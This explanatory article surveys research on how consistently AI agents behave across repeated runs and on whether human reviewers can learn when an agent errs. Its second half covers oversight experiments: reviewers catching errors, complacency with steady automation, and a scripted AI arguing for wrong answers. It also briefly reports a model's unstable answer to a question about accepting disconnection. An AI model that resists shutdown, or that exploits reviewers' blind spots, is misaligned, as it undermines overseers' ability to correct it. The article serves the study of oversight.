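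Real agents fall between A and B. On τ-bench in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 60% of tasks in a single run, but its pass^8 was 25%. B's would be under 2%. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of an agent built on GPT-4, which tried to fix real bugs from open-source software projects, collected in SWE-bench Lite. It fixed 18% of the bugs in an average run and 33% in at least one of the six. If it had had an 18% chance of fixing each bug in each run, it would have fixed about 70% at least once. So this agent was much closer to A than to B, and it probably couldn't have fixed most of the bugs however many times it tried.

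### Steady averages, changing results

The six runs of that agent all scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, even though the set of bugs it fixed changed considerably. This is expected, because good luck on one task cancels bad luck on another. Even B, which is as unpredictable as an agent with 60% accuracy can be, would usually score within about two points of 60% on a benchmark of 500 tasks. A steady average is therefore very weak evidence that a reviewer could predict how the agent will do on a particular task.

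*AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents published in July, tested GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, in five runs. The average quality score was 67 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.94. Of the benchmark's 32 combinations of scenario and user type, the agent passed formal verification in all five runs on 15, failed in all five on one, and had mixed results on the other 16. Those 16 are half of the benchmark, although *AgentLens* describes the instability as concentrated in a small set of cases.

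Total scores were also steady on other recent benchmarks. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), also from July, the success rate of an agent built on GPT-5.4 had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points over three complete runs. Some of that variation may come from the AI model that did the grading, since grading the same runs three times produced a standard deviation of nearly one point. In November, *PhysDesignBench* (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 three times on 26 engineering design tasks. Its average score stayed between 0.305 and 0.326 when the runs were resampled. Neither figure shows whether the agent did well on the same tasks each time.

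Small changes in the average score still matter when comparing models. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 bugs, and found that an agent's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at a temperature of zero. Many published improvements are no larger than this variation.

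The most direct late-2026 evidence on the split between A and B comes from finance. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (November 2026), agents analyze simulated data and decide whether financial returns are predictable. Three recent models, Opus, Sol and Terra, each analyzed 40 data sets three times. Half contained no real relationship and half a weak one. Two runs on the same data set reached different conclusions 12% of the time for Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra.

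The paper also estimates how much of the variance in a single decision comes from differences between runs on the same data, rather than between data sets of the same type. The share due to runs was 26% for Opus, 41% for Sol and 46% for Terra. It would be zero for A, 63% for C and 100% for B. These numbers are rough because there were only 20 data sets of each type. For example, Opus's three runs agreed on 80% of the data sets without a relationship, with a 95% interval of about 58% to 92%. But a quarter to nearly half is a lot for three capable models given identical data. The older and smaller Qwen3-32B did much worse. Its three runs all agreed on 45% of the data sets without a relationship and 15% of those with one, so on average two runs disagreed about 47% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips.

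### Whether agents take the same steps

To compare what agents do along the way, Rabanser and colleagues take every pair of runs of a task and compute two scores:

$$C^{d}_{\text{traj}} = 1 - \operatorname{avg}\big[\mathrm{JSD}(P_i, P_j)\big] \qquad\quad C^{s}_{\text{traj}} = 1 - \operatorname{avg}\left[\frac{d(a_i,a_j)}{\max(|a_i|,|a_j|)}\right]$$

In the score on the left, $P_i$ is the mix of actions in run $i$, such as 50% searches and 50% file reads. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two runs have the same mix and 1 if they share no kinds of action. In the score on the right, $d$ is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into the other's, and dividing by the length of the longer sequence keeps the result between 0 and 1.

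Suppose the refund agent reads the policy, reads the order and proposes a refund in one run, then swaps the first two steps in the next. Both runs contain the same mix of actions, so the left-hand score is 1. Undoing the swap takes two edits in a sequence of three, so the score for order is 0.33.

On the dashboard, scores for the mix of actions run from 0.77 to 0.90, and scores for their order run from 0.58 to 0.78. All 15 agents score lower on order, a pattern that Rabanser and colleagues call "what but not when". Part of the gap comes from how the scores are calculated. If one run has five searches and five reads, and another has six searches and four reads, the difference lowers the mix score by less than 0.01 and the order score by at least 0.10. The agents do reorder their steps, but the two scores aren't on the same scale.

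Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, looked one level lower, at the details an agent fills in when it calls a tool. He tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3, on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Each model did each task ten times at a temperature of 1, for 1,140 runs in all. The tools always gave the same reply to the same call, so any variation started with the model.

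The sequence of tools was quite stable, with an average similarity of 0.87 on nearly the same edit-based score that Rabanser and colleagues use for order. This is higher than the score of any agent they tested, probably because most of Yagubyan's tasks need only about one to three tool calls. The arguments, meaning the names, dates, search terms and message texts in each call, overlapped by only 0.69. On deliberately vague requests like "What should I focus on this week?" the overlap fell to 0.52. Fewer than 5% of pairs of final messages to the user matched exactly.

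Only consistency in the choice of tools predicted success. Where the sequence of tools was stable (a similarity of 0.90 or more), agents completed 90.2% of runs correctly, compared with 61.2% where it was less stable. Variation in the arguments was not significantly related to success. Yagubyan concludes that this variation is harmless, since an agent that looks up "alice" finds the same person as one that looks up "Alice".

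That conclusion is too general, for two reasons. First, he counts a run as successful only if the agent called certain tools. Skipping one therefore fails the run and also makes the sequence less stable, so part of the relationship between stability and success follows from his definition. Second, most arguments in his tasks could vary without making the run fail. At the refund desk, the amount is an argument, so an agent can call the right tool and still pay £600 instead of £60. On the airline tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation of the rules they checked.

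Several studies have found that runs diverge early. In Yagubyan's tasks, 60% of first differences came within the first two tool calls. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* finds that runs often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens and then pursue different strategies. This might help reviewers who read logs, because an unusual start is easier to notice than an unusual 40th step.

A difference in steps between two runs may not matter. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) presents a metric that tries to count only the differences that do. It uses a language model trained to spot contradictions to estimate how much two runs from the same starting point will contradict each other from there on. On Qwen models, the method improved agents' progress on their tasks in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, and reduced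 a measure of variation between runs in seven.

### When consistent agents are wrong

How much a reviewer should trust consistency depends on how often consistent agents are right. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) has the most detailed data. Its ICML 2026 workshop version covers 200 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Four models answered each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs. The agent had only three tools, for searching, retrieving a passage, and submitting an answer.

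Even with so few tools, the models averaged 2.3 to 4.2 different routes per ten runs. The last two columns below compare questions where a model took at most two routes with questions where it took four or more.

| Model | Average routes in ten runs | Accuracy, two routes or fewer | Accuracy, four routes or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 86% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 86% | 53% |
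| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 87% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 82% | 65% |

Much of this gap is due to difficulty, because hard questions make agents both vary their route and fail. After controlling for difficulty, Mehta still finds a clear relationship between the two for Gemini, a weak one for GPT-5 and Llama, and none for Claude. So when Claude takes the same route every time, a reviewer can infer little more than that the question is probably easy.

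On the 36 hardest questions, consistent behavior often meant that a model had settled on a wrong answer. In 61 cases, a model took at most two routes on one of these questions, and in 52 of them its most common answer was marked wrong. About 30% of those 52 were marking errors (the marking program rejected "Pasek and Paul" because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul"), which leaves around 36 cases in which the model had settled on a wrong answer. In another 42 cases, a model took four or more routes and never got the answer right. These cases would look perfectly consistent under a pass-or-fail score, even though the model kept changing its route.

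In a small test on 20 of the questions, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero made Claude and Gemini more consistent but no more accurate. At 0.7, Claude took an average of 1.7 different routes per question over five runs, and Gemini took 2.2. At zero, each model took the same route every time it repeated a question. Accuracy was 85% for Claude and 75% for Gemini at both temperatures.

Taking the majority answer of three runs also helped little. It raised Llama's accuracy from 73.6% to 75.6% and the other models' by less than a percentage point. If Llama had had a 73.6% chance of getting each question right, voting would have raised its accuracy to about 83%. Most of the errors therefore occurred in several runs of the same question.

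Coding agents repeat their errors even more consistently. In a separate study, *Confident and Wrong* (2026), Mehta ran four models five times each on 50 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, at a temperature of 0.5. He compared how often an agent submitted a fix with how often the fix passed the project's tests.

| Model | Runs that submitted a fix | Runs whose fix passed | Bugs with five submissions and no pass |
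|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

For most bugs, either all five runs succeeded or none did. GPT-5 fixed 31 of the 50 bugs (62%) at least once. If each run had a 44% chance of fixing each bug, five runs would have fixed nearly 95% of the bugs at least once. On the 19 bugs GPT-5 never fixed, its five patches were far more alike than patches for unrelated bugs, so it was not failing in a new way each time.

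One of the bugs, in the astronomy library Astropy, shows how this happens. The program silently converted a certain kind of array into another type when a user added it to a table, and the correct fix was to delete the four lines that did the conversion. Claude instead interpreted the task as adding a warning that the behavior would change in future. In all five runs, it spent 30 to 50 steps on the warning, submitted it, and failed. GPT-5 made the same mistake in seven steps. Someone who compared Claude's five runs would have taken their consistency as a sign that it understood the task.

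An agent can be consistent in one respect and vary in another. Of the four models, Claude took the most consistent number of steps from run to run but produced the least similar patches. *Confident and Wrong* describes Claude's patches as the most similar, but the paper's own figures show the opposite. Across all 200 combinations of model and bug, Mehta found almost no correlation between variation in the number of steps and variation in the patches, so a reviewer who gets used to an agent's pace may learn nothing about its fixes.

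### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask what share of a model's errors are the repeating kind, and how that share changes as models improve. They want to know whether a very capable AI that goes wrong will steadily pursue the wrong goal or behave erratically, like a hot mess. For a reviewer, the same split separates errors that recur from errors that come and go. They use a standard formula from statistics:

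$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of individual runs around that average. Error-incoherence is the fraction of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

For a task that an agent passes with probability $p$, the error is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. Agents A, B and C all have an error of 0.4. Variance accounts for none of A's error, 60% of B's (0.24 out of 0.4) and 38% of C's (0.15 out of 0.4). Hägele and colleagues apply this version to coding, scoring each of a project's tests separately. For multiple-choice questions, they use a related formula based on the probability the model gives each option.

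Researchers collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all models from 2025. The questions came from tests of science and general knowledge, SWE-bench Verified, and a set of questions about AI safety. On one safety question, about whether it would accept being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers almost every time.

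The clearest result is that the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This held for every kind of task tested. Because harder questions take longer, the study also compared runs of the same question. Runs longer than the median were about as accurate as shorter ones, but variance made up substantially more of their error. Telling a model to reason for longer slightly reduced variance's share of the error for every model except Sonnet 4. It seems that an unusually long run is a sign of trouble, whereas a larger reasoning budget gives the model a chance to correct itself.

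Model size had mixed effects on how consistent errors were. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors from both bias and variance. Variance fell faster than bias on easy questions, so the remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster and the remaining errors became more erratic, though Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar trend on hard general-knowledge questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

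The share of a model's error due to variance can rise even as the model becomes easier to predict. If B's success rate rose from 60% to 90% on every task, that share would also rise from 60% to 90%, but the variance itself would fall from 0.24 to 0.09, and two runs would disagree 18% of the time instead of 48%. The reviewer would be surprised less often, even though almost every remaining error would be a surprise. In the multiple-choice results, part of the variance comes from changes in the input, because Hägele and colleagues changed the worked examples in the prompt between some of the runs. Their coding runs don't have this problem.

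These findings seem to conflict with Mehta's, where agents failed on hard tasks by repeating themselves. Both could be true if agents tend to repeat the same mistake when they misread a task quickly, but their results tend to vary from run to run when they search for a long time. Mehta did find that bugs with five wrong submissions tended to have shorter runs, but the correlation was weak (−0.26) and pooled four models with very different habits. GPT-5 averaged 10 steps and often repeated a wrong fix, while Gemini averaged 79 steps and rarely did, so the correlation may reflect differences between the models more than the effect of run length. Testing this explanation would take many runs of one model on the same bugs, with short and long runs compared separately.

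### What repeated runs leave out

None of these studies tested human reviewers. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that fails on the same tasks every time is "far more manageable" than one like B, which is true if someone can work out which tasks those are. The researchers could do this because they had an answer key and at least five runs of every task, but a reviewer usually has only one run and no answer key.

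Mehta's coding results give a reason for doubt. In every run, all four models failed to fix the same eight of the 50 bugs. Mehta calls bugs like these interpretation traps because the obvious reading of the bug report points away from the real fix. An agent that fails this way every time is as predictable as agent A, at least to someone who already knows the answer. But the reviewer reads the same bug report and may well find the wrong fix just as convincing.

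## Experiments on whether people can learn when a system errs

A reviewer has to work out an agent's error boundary from ordinary use. Researchers have studied how well people do this by giving them a series of cases on which an AI is sometimes wrong and testing whether they learn which cases it gets wrong. They usually simulate the AI so they can control when it errs.

Some of these experiments ask participants to predict whether the AI will be right, some record whether they rely on it, and some ask how much they trust it. These measures can give different answers for the same person. If the refund reviewer expects an agent to be right 90% of the time, they should predict that each proposal is right but still check it, because checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 5%. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a review of 88 studies, found that researchers also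 disagree about what a mental model is and how to elicit one, so results from different experiments are hard to combine.

### Learning where Marvin fails

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports the closest test of whether people need a system's errors to follow a pattern. Online workers played a game in which they decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. For each object, an AI called Marvin gave a verdict, and the player either accepted it or pressed a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing.

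Marvin is simulated. The researchers randomly generated the rule for which objects are defective, so that nobody could learn to spot defects and people could earn much only by learning when Marvin was wrong. The game records whether people rely on Marvin, which comes close to measuring whether they can predict when it is wrong.

Each object has a few visible features, such as size, shape and color. In the simplest version, Marvin was always wrong about objects with a certain pair of features, such as small circles, and always right about everything else. The researchers hired 25 workers for each condition through Amazon Mechanical Turk, then dropped the quarter with the lowest scores to remove people who weren't making an effort. This left about 19 per condition. The cut also removed anyone who tried and failed to learn, so the results probably overstate how well people in general learn when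 Marvin errs.

On average, workers made better choices as the game went on. The log of one worker, for whom Marvin failed on small circles, shows how this can happen. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began to check small red circles but kept accepting small blue ones. After several more losses, the worker was checking the blue ones too, but then made a mistake on another red one. The worker apparently realized only around round 45 that color didn't matter, and made every choice correctly from then on.

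Workers earned less when Marvin's errors followed a more complicated rule, such as "red squares and also small circles". They also tended to earn less when the objects had more features, which fits Gans's result that learning slows as tasks differ in more ways.

Bansal and colleagues studied randomness by varying how strictly Marvin's errors followed the rule. The table shows their four settings, using small circles to represent the error region. The last two columns give the average earnings from accepting Marvin's verdict, calculated from the payoffs.

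| Setting | Errors on small circles | Errors on other objects | Accepting on small circles | Accepting on other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents |
| One-sided | 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents |
| One-sided, looser | 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents |
| Two-sided | 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent |

The best policy in all four settings is to compute on small circles and accept on everything else. In the first three settings, the share of workers who made the best choice rose to 100% during the game. In the two-sided setting, it stayed close to 50%.

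So workers could cope with a fair amount of randomness, but not with errors on objects that Marvin usually got right. In the looser one-sided setting, Marvin's performance was harder to predict on a small circle than on any object in the two-sided setting (a variance of 0.21 against 0.13), but workers still learned to check small circles.

This makes sense if workers were looking for a rule. When errors are one-sided, every mistake helps them locate the error region. If a quarter of the objects were small circles, about 35% of Marvin's mistakes in the two-sided setting would be on other objects, and each would suggest a rule that doesn't exist.

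### What else changed in the two-sided game

Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers minimize the randomness of a system's errors, and consider giving up a little accuracy to do so. But the two-sided setting also gave workers less reason to learn. A worker who computed on every object gave up only 1 cent on each safe object in that setting, compared with 4 cents in the others. Some workers may have understood the rule fairly well but decided that accepting was hardly worth the risk.

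Many workers would also have drawn the wrong conclusion by chance. Marvin's true error rate on safe objects was 15%, close to the 20% at which accepting its verdicts breaks even under these payoffs. Over 20 safe objects, about 35% of workers who accepted every verdict would have made no money or lost some. Given what they had seen, it was reasonable for them to go back to the compute button.

Comparing the one-sided and two-sided Marvin also does not isolate the effect of randomness. The two-sided Marvin errs on safe objects as well as small circles, so with the same 85% rate it is less accurate than the one-sided Marvin unless small circles are rarer. If they are rarer, workers get fewer chances to learn about them.

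Still, 50% is no better than a coin flip. Even if the researchers scored each choice by whether Marvin was right in that round, a worker who knew the rule would have reached 85%. Random errors among the safe cases probably make a boundary harder to learn, but we can't tell from the experiment how much of the failure they caused.

A cleaner version of the game could hold the value of learning constant by paying about 7.5 cents for each correct accept in the two-sided setting, so that safe objects would again be worth 4 cents on average. Comparisons of this kind seem to be uncommon. *Navigating AI Errors*, a July 2026 paper for the annual meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that little prior research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

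### Errors that only look random

Bansal and colleagues call an error boundary stochastic when the features a person can see don't cleanly separate the AI's errors from its successes. They give three reasons this happens. Developers may keep a model simple so that it works well on new data, which causes it to get some borderline cases wrong. The model may use information the person doesn't have, so cases that look identical to the person can differ in the model's input. And the outcome being predicted may itself be partly random. The term doesn't refer to run-to-run variance, since a model could have all three problems and still give the same output every time it receives the same input.

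To a player, an error on a large square looks equally random whether Marvin reacted to a scratch the player can't see or flipped a coin. The refund reviewer is in much the same position because they hardly ever see the same request twice. The experiment is therefore relevant to run-to-run variance, even though it didn't test for it.

The remedy depends on the cause of the errors. If they come from information the reviewer can't see, the shop can show the reviewer more of the agent's input, and the reviewer may then learn to predict them. This doesn't help with errors from sampling, but the shop can reduce those by making the agent more consistent or expose them by running it again.

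### Learning from a signal in the output

Workers in the assembly-line game had only the object to help them judge when the system would err. A real reviewer can also look at what the AI produced, and many AI systems report how confident they are. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to use reported confidence when it is misleading.

The 200 participants watched a one-second animation of moving dots. A simulated AI then reported which color had the most dots and how confident it was, to the nearest 10%. Participants judged whether the AI was correct, earned a cent if they got this right, and found out immediately. They did this 50 times, which took about nine minutes. The colors actually had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only clue to whether it was correct. It was right half the time.

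Each participant saw one of four kinds of confidence score. The standard scores were high when the AI was right and low when it was wrong. Two other kinds were shifted, one upward so that the AI seemed overconfident and one downward so that it seemed underconfident. The fourth kind was reversed, so the AI was usually wrong when its score was high. The table shows how often participants judged the AI correctly.

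| Confidence scores | First ten trials | Last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, participants did as well with the shifted scores as with the standard ones. To explain how they learned, Li and Steyvers fitted a model in which a participant converts the AI's stated confidence $c$ into a personal estimate $v$ of the chance that it is right:

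$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is the participant's baseline trust, and $w$ is the weight they give to the AI's confidence. Someone with $b = 0$ and $w = 1$ treats the AI's confidence as its chance of being right. The average participant started with $b$ at 0.60 and $w$ at 0.69, and so read a confidence of 50% as a 65% chance of being right, and 10% as a 29% chance. After every trial, the model compares $v$ with the outcome and adjusts $b$ and $w$ slightly.

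With overconfident scores, a participant only has to lower $b$. With reversed scores, $w$ has to go from positive to negative, and many people never managed this. In the reversed condition, 44% of participants were still at or below 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in each of the other conditions. The fitted $w$ ended at −2.15 on average among people who learned and at 0.01 among those who didn't. Those who didn't learn had evidently noticed that high confidence didn't mean the AI was right, and stopped using the scores without discovering that high confidence meant it was more likely to be wrong.

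This is good evidence that errors need only be learnable. The AI was right half the time and nothing in the dots showed when, so it was as unpredictable as possible from the task alone. With the scores, an ideal observer could have judged it correctly 97% of the time. The scores could even be badly off, as long as their relationship to the truth stayed the same across trials.

Real signals are much less clear than those in Li and Steyvers's experiment, where the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped very little and participants had nothing else to attend to. A refund reviewer would read the agent's explanation, the order record and the customer's message, and would rarely get 50 verified results in nine minutes.

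### Learning without the right answers

Participants in both of these experiments got feedback after every round. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared people who got such feedback with people who didn't. The researchers instructed a real language model to argue for a particular answer. They measured reliance by recording whether participants ended up with that answer, and asked about trust in a survey afterwards.

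Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each question had two options, and people in a trial run got only 47% right. Participants then discussed five of them with the model, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time, or never. The fifth conversation tested how much the model influenced participants after that record.

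When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the model that had always been wrong persuaded participants 48% of the time and the one that had always been right 38%. Jones and colleagues treat the two models as equally persuasive in that condition.

The always-wrong model was perfectly consistent. On a question with two options, it was as informative as the always-right one, because anyone who realized it was always wrong could have picked the other answer. But consistency didn't help participants who couldn't find out whether the model was right. Participants also tended to trust the model from the start and relied on it less only after they saw it fail, so they kept relying on a model whose errors stayed hidden.

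The model that was right half the time allows a rough comparison between steady and erratic errors. In the first experiment, in which 123 students received feedback, the always-right model moved participants' confidence significantly further than the half-right one did. The difference between the half-right and always-wrong models was not statistically significant. Four conversations are very few for telling these two apart, and each group had only about 40 people.

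This result matters at the refund desk because a reviewer there learns little about the proposals they don't open, whereas the players in Marvin's factory found out the truth whichever button they pressed. A reviewer who doesn't open proposals about late deliveries can't tell an agent that wrongly refunds every late delivery from one that gets them all right.

### How fast beliefs change, and how far they spread

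People don't necessarily make full use of the feedback they have. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use one AI for three kinds of task. Its answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time at finding grammatical errors, 60% at planning trips, and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten trials of each, in varying order. On each trial they chose whether to answer for themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and reported how likely the AI was to be right next time. The study thus measured prediction and reliance, and also included questions about trust.

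The AI's errors were random within each of the three kinds of task, so participants could learn only how often it erred on each kind. In the terms used for agents A and B, differences between the kinds of task accounted for a quarter of the variance in its results, and the rest was unpredictable.

Biswas and colleagues compared them with an ideal learner who follows Bayes' rule. This learner starts with an estimate $p_0$ of the AI's accuracy, held as firmly as if it rested on $S$ earlier trials. After $c$ correct answers and $f$ wrong ones, the estimate becomes

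$$p = \frac{S\,p_0 + c}{S + c + f}$$

Suppose a participant starts the grammar task expecting 60% accuracy, with $S$ equal to 10. If the AI's first answer is wrong, the estimate should fall to about 55%. After ten trials with three correct answers, it should be 45%, still well above the AI's true accuracy of 30%. Participants' estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have under the formula, so this participant would end up at about 52%.

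*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzed the data behind that average and found that 67% of the time, participants reported exactly the same number as before. When they did change their number, they moved it by 95% of the amount Bayes' rule prescribes, compared with 49% across all reports. Changes were more likely when the result was more surprising. These findings don't establish that people learn in jumps, because the 95% comes only from the reports that changed, and participants may have left the slider where it was when a change felt too small to bother with.

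Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. A final estimate 10 points higher on one task went with an opening estimate about 3 points higher on the next. Once the researchers accounted for what participants believed, the AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task made no difference. A reviewer who has seen an agent write excellent product descriptions may therefore start out too trusting of its refund decisions.

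Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover as irrational, which seems too strict. The AI was the same in each task, and a system that does well at one task is often good at others, so people who knew nothing about the next task could reasonably carry over some of their first impression. They would be wrong to give that impression more weight than direct evidence from the new task, and the slow updating within tasks suggests that they might do so for a while.

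Participants let the AI answer more often when they thought it was more accurate, and less often when they felt confident in their own ability.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) also found that people responded only weakly to errors. The researchers showed 577 people ten examples of an AI tool drawing diagrams from written instructions, and planted one, three or five errors in either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The bids measured reliance, and the procedure gave participants a reason to bid honestly.

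The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three, and 21 cents after five. Someone who cared only about average winnings, and took the ten examples at face value, would have bid 45 cents after one error and 25 after five. The observed success rate justified a drop of 20 cents, and bids fell by 6. (Participants had to write the instructions themselves and may have doubted their own skill, which could explain why bids after one error were so far below 45 cents.)

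The average bid was similar whether the tool made errors on simple diagrams (23 cents) or complex ones (25 cents), and the gap could easily be chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more, because a tool that fails at easy things and succeeds at hard ones is confusing.

Anthis and colleagues explain this result by distinguishing whether an AI's pattern of errors matches what people expect from whether people can see the pattern clearly. A calculator's abilities are very unlike a person's, but people can easily predict what it will do well. Both error patterns in the experiment were equally regular, so participants may have found them equally clear. They may just as well have missed the patterns and reacted only to the number of errors. Average bids can't show which happened, because a person who had learned the pattern would bid high on some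 diagrams and low on others, and averaging hides that difference. Anthis and colleagues suggest that future experiments vary how easily people can learn the error pattern, which would come much closer to testing whether supervision needs consistency.

People may also generalize poorly from the examples they see. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier work in which watching an AI do one task often did not improve people's predictions of how it would do on a different one.

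### Seeing skill in a lucky record

An erratic agent's record of successes and failures is partly luck, so a reviewer has to decide how much to infer from it. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) tested whether how much people infer depends on who or what they think produced the record. They recruited 900 people and analyzed responses from 810, after excluding the fastest and slowest.

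Each participant saw 24 sequences of eight results, such as six successes and two failures, and decided each time whether to count on the next result being a success. Everyone saw the same sequences. One group was told the sequences were stock-price predictions by an AI model, a second that they were predictions by a person, and a third that they were rolls of a die, where success meant a number above an unknown threshold. The sequences attributed to the AI did come from ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot.

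People treated the AI's record much like a person's. When most of the eight results were failures, participants counted on the AI to succeed next in slightly more than 20% of decisions, and when most were successes, they did so in about 80%. The difference was slightly larger for human forecasters, but for dice the share rose only from about 40% to 65%. Participants who saw dice also expected streaks to reverse, and counted on success less often when the successes came late in the sequence. The timing mattered much less for the AI and the human forecasters.

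The caution about dice was a mistake because the threshold stayed the same within each sequence, so a good record suggested a low threshold. If all six thresholds were equally likely initially, the chance of another success after six successes in eight tries would be about 70%, regardless of the order of successes and failures. It seems that people may ignore evidence about how often a process succeeds when they think of it as random.

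With an AI, the danger is that people will trust it because of a lucky record. Someone who predicted stock movements by flipping a coin would get at least six out of eight right about 14% of the time, and most people who saw such a record would have relied on the next prediction.

Agent B, which has a 60% chance of success on every task, could give a reviewer a false picture of its strengths and weaknesses. If the reviewer checked eight of B's proposals in each of 20 categories of request, B would succeed at least six times in about six categories, and three times or fewer in three or four. A reviewer who took this as evidence of skill would conclude that B was strong in the first group and weak in the second, and would start approving proposals in the first group unchecked, even though B is no better there than anywhere else. An erratic agent can therefore leave a reviewer with detailed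 and confident beliefs about weak spots that don't exist, which may be worse than having no beliefs about where it is weak.

### When an update moves the boundary

Even an accurate map goes out of date when the developer changes the model. In an earlier paper, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, proposed that developers measure an update's compatibility with users' experience as well as its accuracy. An update is compatible to the extent that the new version still gets right what the old one got right:

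$$\text{compatibility} = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version gets right}}$$

Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 requests and gets 100 of them wrong, all of them late deliveries. The reviewer has learned this and checks every late delivery, so no errors reach customers. A new version makes only 60 errors, but 40 of them are on gift cards, which the old version always got right. The new version still gets 860 of the old version's 900 correct requests right, so its compatibility is about 96%. The agent's accuracy has risen from 90% to 94%, but 40 errors now reach customers. At £60 each, they cost the shop £2,400. The reviewer has no reason to open gift-card requests, so the errors may go unnoticed for some time.

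Bansal and colleagues showed that people working with an AI can get worse results as a team after an update to a model that is more accurate but incompatible with what they had learned about the old one. They also trained models for three high-stakes classification tasks and found that standard methods did not produce compatible updates. These results are a reason not to rely on Gans's assumption that updates never make an AI worse at any task. Bansal and colleagues propose retraining models with an extra penalty for errors the old model didn't make. Developers can raise the penalty to protect what users have learned or lower it to gain accuracy.

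They worked with classifiers, which give one answer per case. The measure needs care when applied to an agent that varies between runs, because such an agent isn't fully compatible even with itself. If we rerun agent B on the tasks it got right in one run, it will get 60% of them right. The mixed agent C would score 75%, and A would score 100%. By this measure, agent B changes more between two runs of the same version than the refund agent did in its update.

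A developer who runs the old and new versions once each would blame the update for all of this variation. The developer has to run both versions several times and compare their success rates on each kind of request to find out what the update changed. The reviewer at the refund desk, who sees each request once, would need to check many gift-card refunds to tell whether the agent has become worse or a bad week was due to chance.

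## Experiments on whether steadier automation is watched less closely

Consistent behavior should make it easier to learn how an agent behaves, but a reviewer who thinks they already know may stop watching. Psychologists who study cockpits call this complacency, the failure to monitor an automated system closely enough to notice its errors. In their experiments, people monitored automation less well when its reliability was constant than when it kept changing. This is the best evidence against simply demanding that agents be as consistent as possible.

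### Watching the gauges

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) report two experiments in which 40 people used a flight simulator on a personal computer. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system watched the gauges for malfunctions. The automation missed some, and people had to catch those themselves. The share of malfunctions it caught either stayed the same through four half-hour sessions or switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people caught far fewer of the automation's misses when its reliability was constant than when it varied.

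*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on 24 people, apparently those in the first of the two experiments. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, the pointer on one of four gauges drifted off center. If the automation detected the fault, a red light came on and the fault was corrected automatically within four seconds. If it didn't, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds from the start of the fault to spot it and press a key.

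| Automation | Malfunctions it caught per block | Left for the person |
|---|---|---|
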